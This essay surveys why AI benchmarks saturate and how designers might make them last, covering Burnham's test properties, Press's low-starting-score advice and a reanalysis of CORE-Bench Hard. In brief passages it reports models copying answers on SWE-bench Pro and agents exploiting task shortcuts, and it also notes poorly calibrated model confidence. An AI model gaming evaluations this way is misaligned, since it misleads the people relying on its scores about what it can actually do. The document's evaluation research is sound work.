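These scores are far above the 3% on Erdős's problems, even though First Proof is much harder to grade. Its problems already had short proofs, which seems to have mattered more than whether a program could check them. Human grading allows a wider choice of problems, since nobody has to formalise them, but referees must repeat the grading for every new system.

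### Which of Burnham's choices has bought the most time

Burnham argued in Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) that models had overtaken the classic test design. Classic tests use only text, take an expert a few hours at most, are easy to grade and stay within human ability. He argued that new tests should give up at least one of these four properties.

Moving beyond text-only tests has worked poorly so far. In Burnham's example, models had to match furniture parts to assembly steps using a manual and a labelled photograph of the parts. The best models identified the right step for about 40% of the parts. He also included ARC-AGI and other game-like tests in this group. On ARC-AGI-3, in which models must work out unfamiliar environments, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in OpenAI's September comparison. The two models came out less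 than two months apart. OpenAI changed two settings for Astra's run, which may account for some of the difference.

Making tasks longer has not delayed saturation much either. The best score on SWE-bench Pro passed 90% after 14 months, and models had solved MirrorCode's early tasks before its release. Burnham cited another warning: on a test of whether models can keep track of a great deal of text, Claude Mythos Preview scored 80%, while earlier models had scored below 40%. OSWorld 2.0 may last longer, but the published partial scores aren't enough to tell.

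Using tasks whose outputs are hard to grade seems more promising. The best score on FrontierCode 2.0 is about half the best score on SWE-bench Pro, and in METR's November results, models also did worse on work that required judgment. Burnham suggests using competitions and reviews in which people already judge each other, as at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges marked AI solutions by the usual rules. First Proof is a reason for caution, because models passed most of its problems in the second round.

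Tests that use open problems, which no human has solved, have the most room left for improvement. Three-quarters of the Erdős conjectures remained unsolved at the end of October, and the best benchmark score at launch was 3%. But this approach also has the shortest track record, and a low score in the first two months is weak evidence that a test will last. FrontierMath Tier 4 began at 6% and was nearly solved 14 months later. The stronger argument for open problems is that nobody has shown that the hardest ones are solvable, so their difficulty isn't limited by what their authors knew.

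Some tests can measure performance beyond human ability without using unsolved problems. PostTrainBench measures how well an AI system can improve another model through further training, and the best result in May was 51.1%. AlgoTune measures how much a system can speed up numerical programs. Scores on such tests can keep rising after models pass the human baseline.

### Starting near zero

Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, advises benchmark designers to aim for the lowest possible first scores. According to El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, a new test should start between 0.1% and 10%, and one that starts at 80% is already too easy to be useful. Press even recommends aiming for "-200%", meaning questions so hard that models could become three times as good and still score zero.

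Following this advice lengthens a test's life but doesn't slow the climb from 10% to 90%. At 0.2 log-odds a month, starting at 1% instead of 10% adds a year, and starting at 0.1% adds almost another year. During the added time the test can barely distinguish models, since a model with a true score of 0.1% would usually solve none of 100 tasks.

Scores on both parts of FrontierMath started in Press's range, and the best score on each part passed 90% in less than two years. A low starting score therefore mainly protects against models improving while the designers are still building the test, as happened with MirrorCode.

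The score can also be low for the wrong reasons. shash42 argues in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that designers should instead consider every way someone could raise the score, because models and developers will find the simplest ones. SWE-bench Pro's 23.3% looked like a good starting score under Press's approach, though slightly high. But it was low partly because of tight run limits and unfair tests, and some models later found they could copy the answers.

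### Using a test after it saturates

Instead of building another test, researchers can use the old one to answer different questions. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* with CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent must reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data.

High scores made the test's faults easier to find, because weaker agents had rarely got far enough to reveal them. Nadgir and colleagues read records of the agents' work and found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as results that an agent could read from an existing file. After corrections and the addition of ten new tasks, the best agent still scored 100% on the 39 tasks, and the next four each scored 97.4%.

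Scores on the same tasks still differed widely between scaffolds. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex but 51.3% in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent and 82.1% in another scaffold, OpenCode. Someone choosing a system would learn more from the scores for each combination of model and scaffold than from a ranking of the models' best scores.

Nadgir and colleagues also ran five OpenAI models five more times and asked for their confidence in each answer. The models passed 93% of the attempts, but their average confidence was 32.1%. That confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so it would not help a user decide which results to check.

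There is less reason to keep a saturated test when the remaining differences between agents are small. With 39 tasks, one failure changes the score by 2.6 points, so comparing two very reliable agents would take many repeated runs. Nadgir and colleagues also found that working with an agent roughly halved the time people needed to reproduce 20 real papers. Because that experiment measured people's work on real papers, it supports running more such experiments rather than keeping the old test.

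Cost is easier to compare because it can keep falling after scores stop rising. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, GLM 5.3 Flash stands out for its low price rather than its score.
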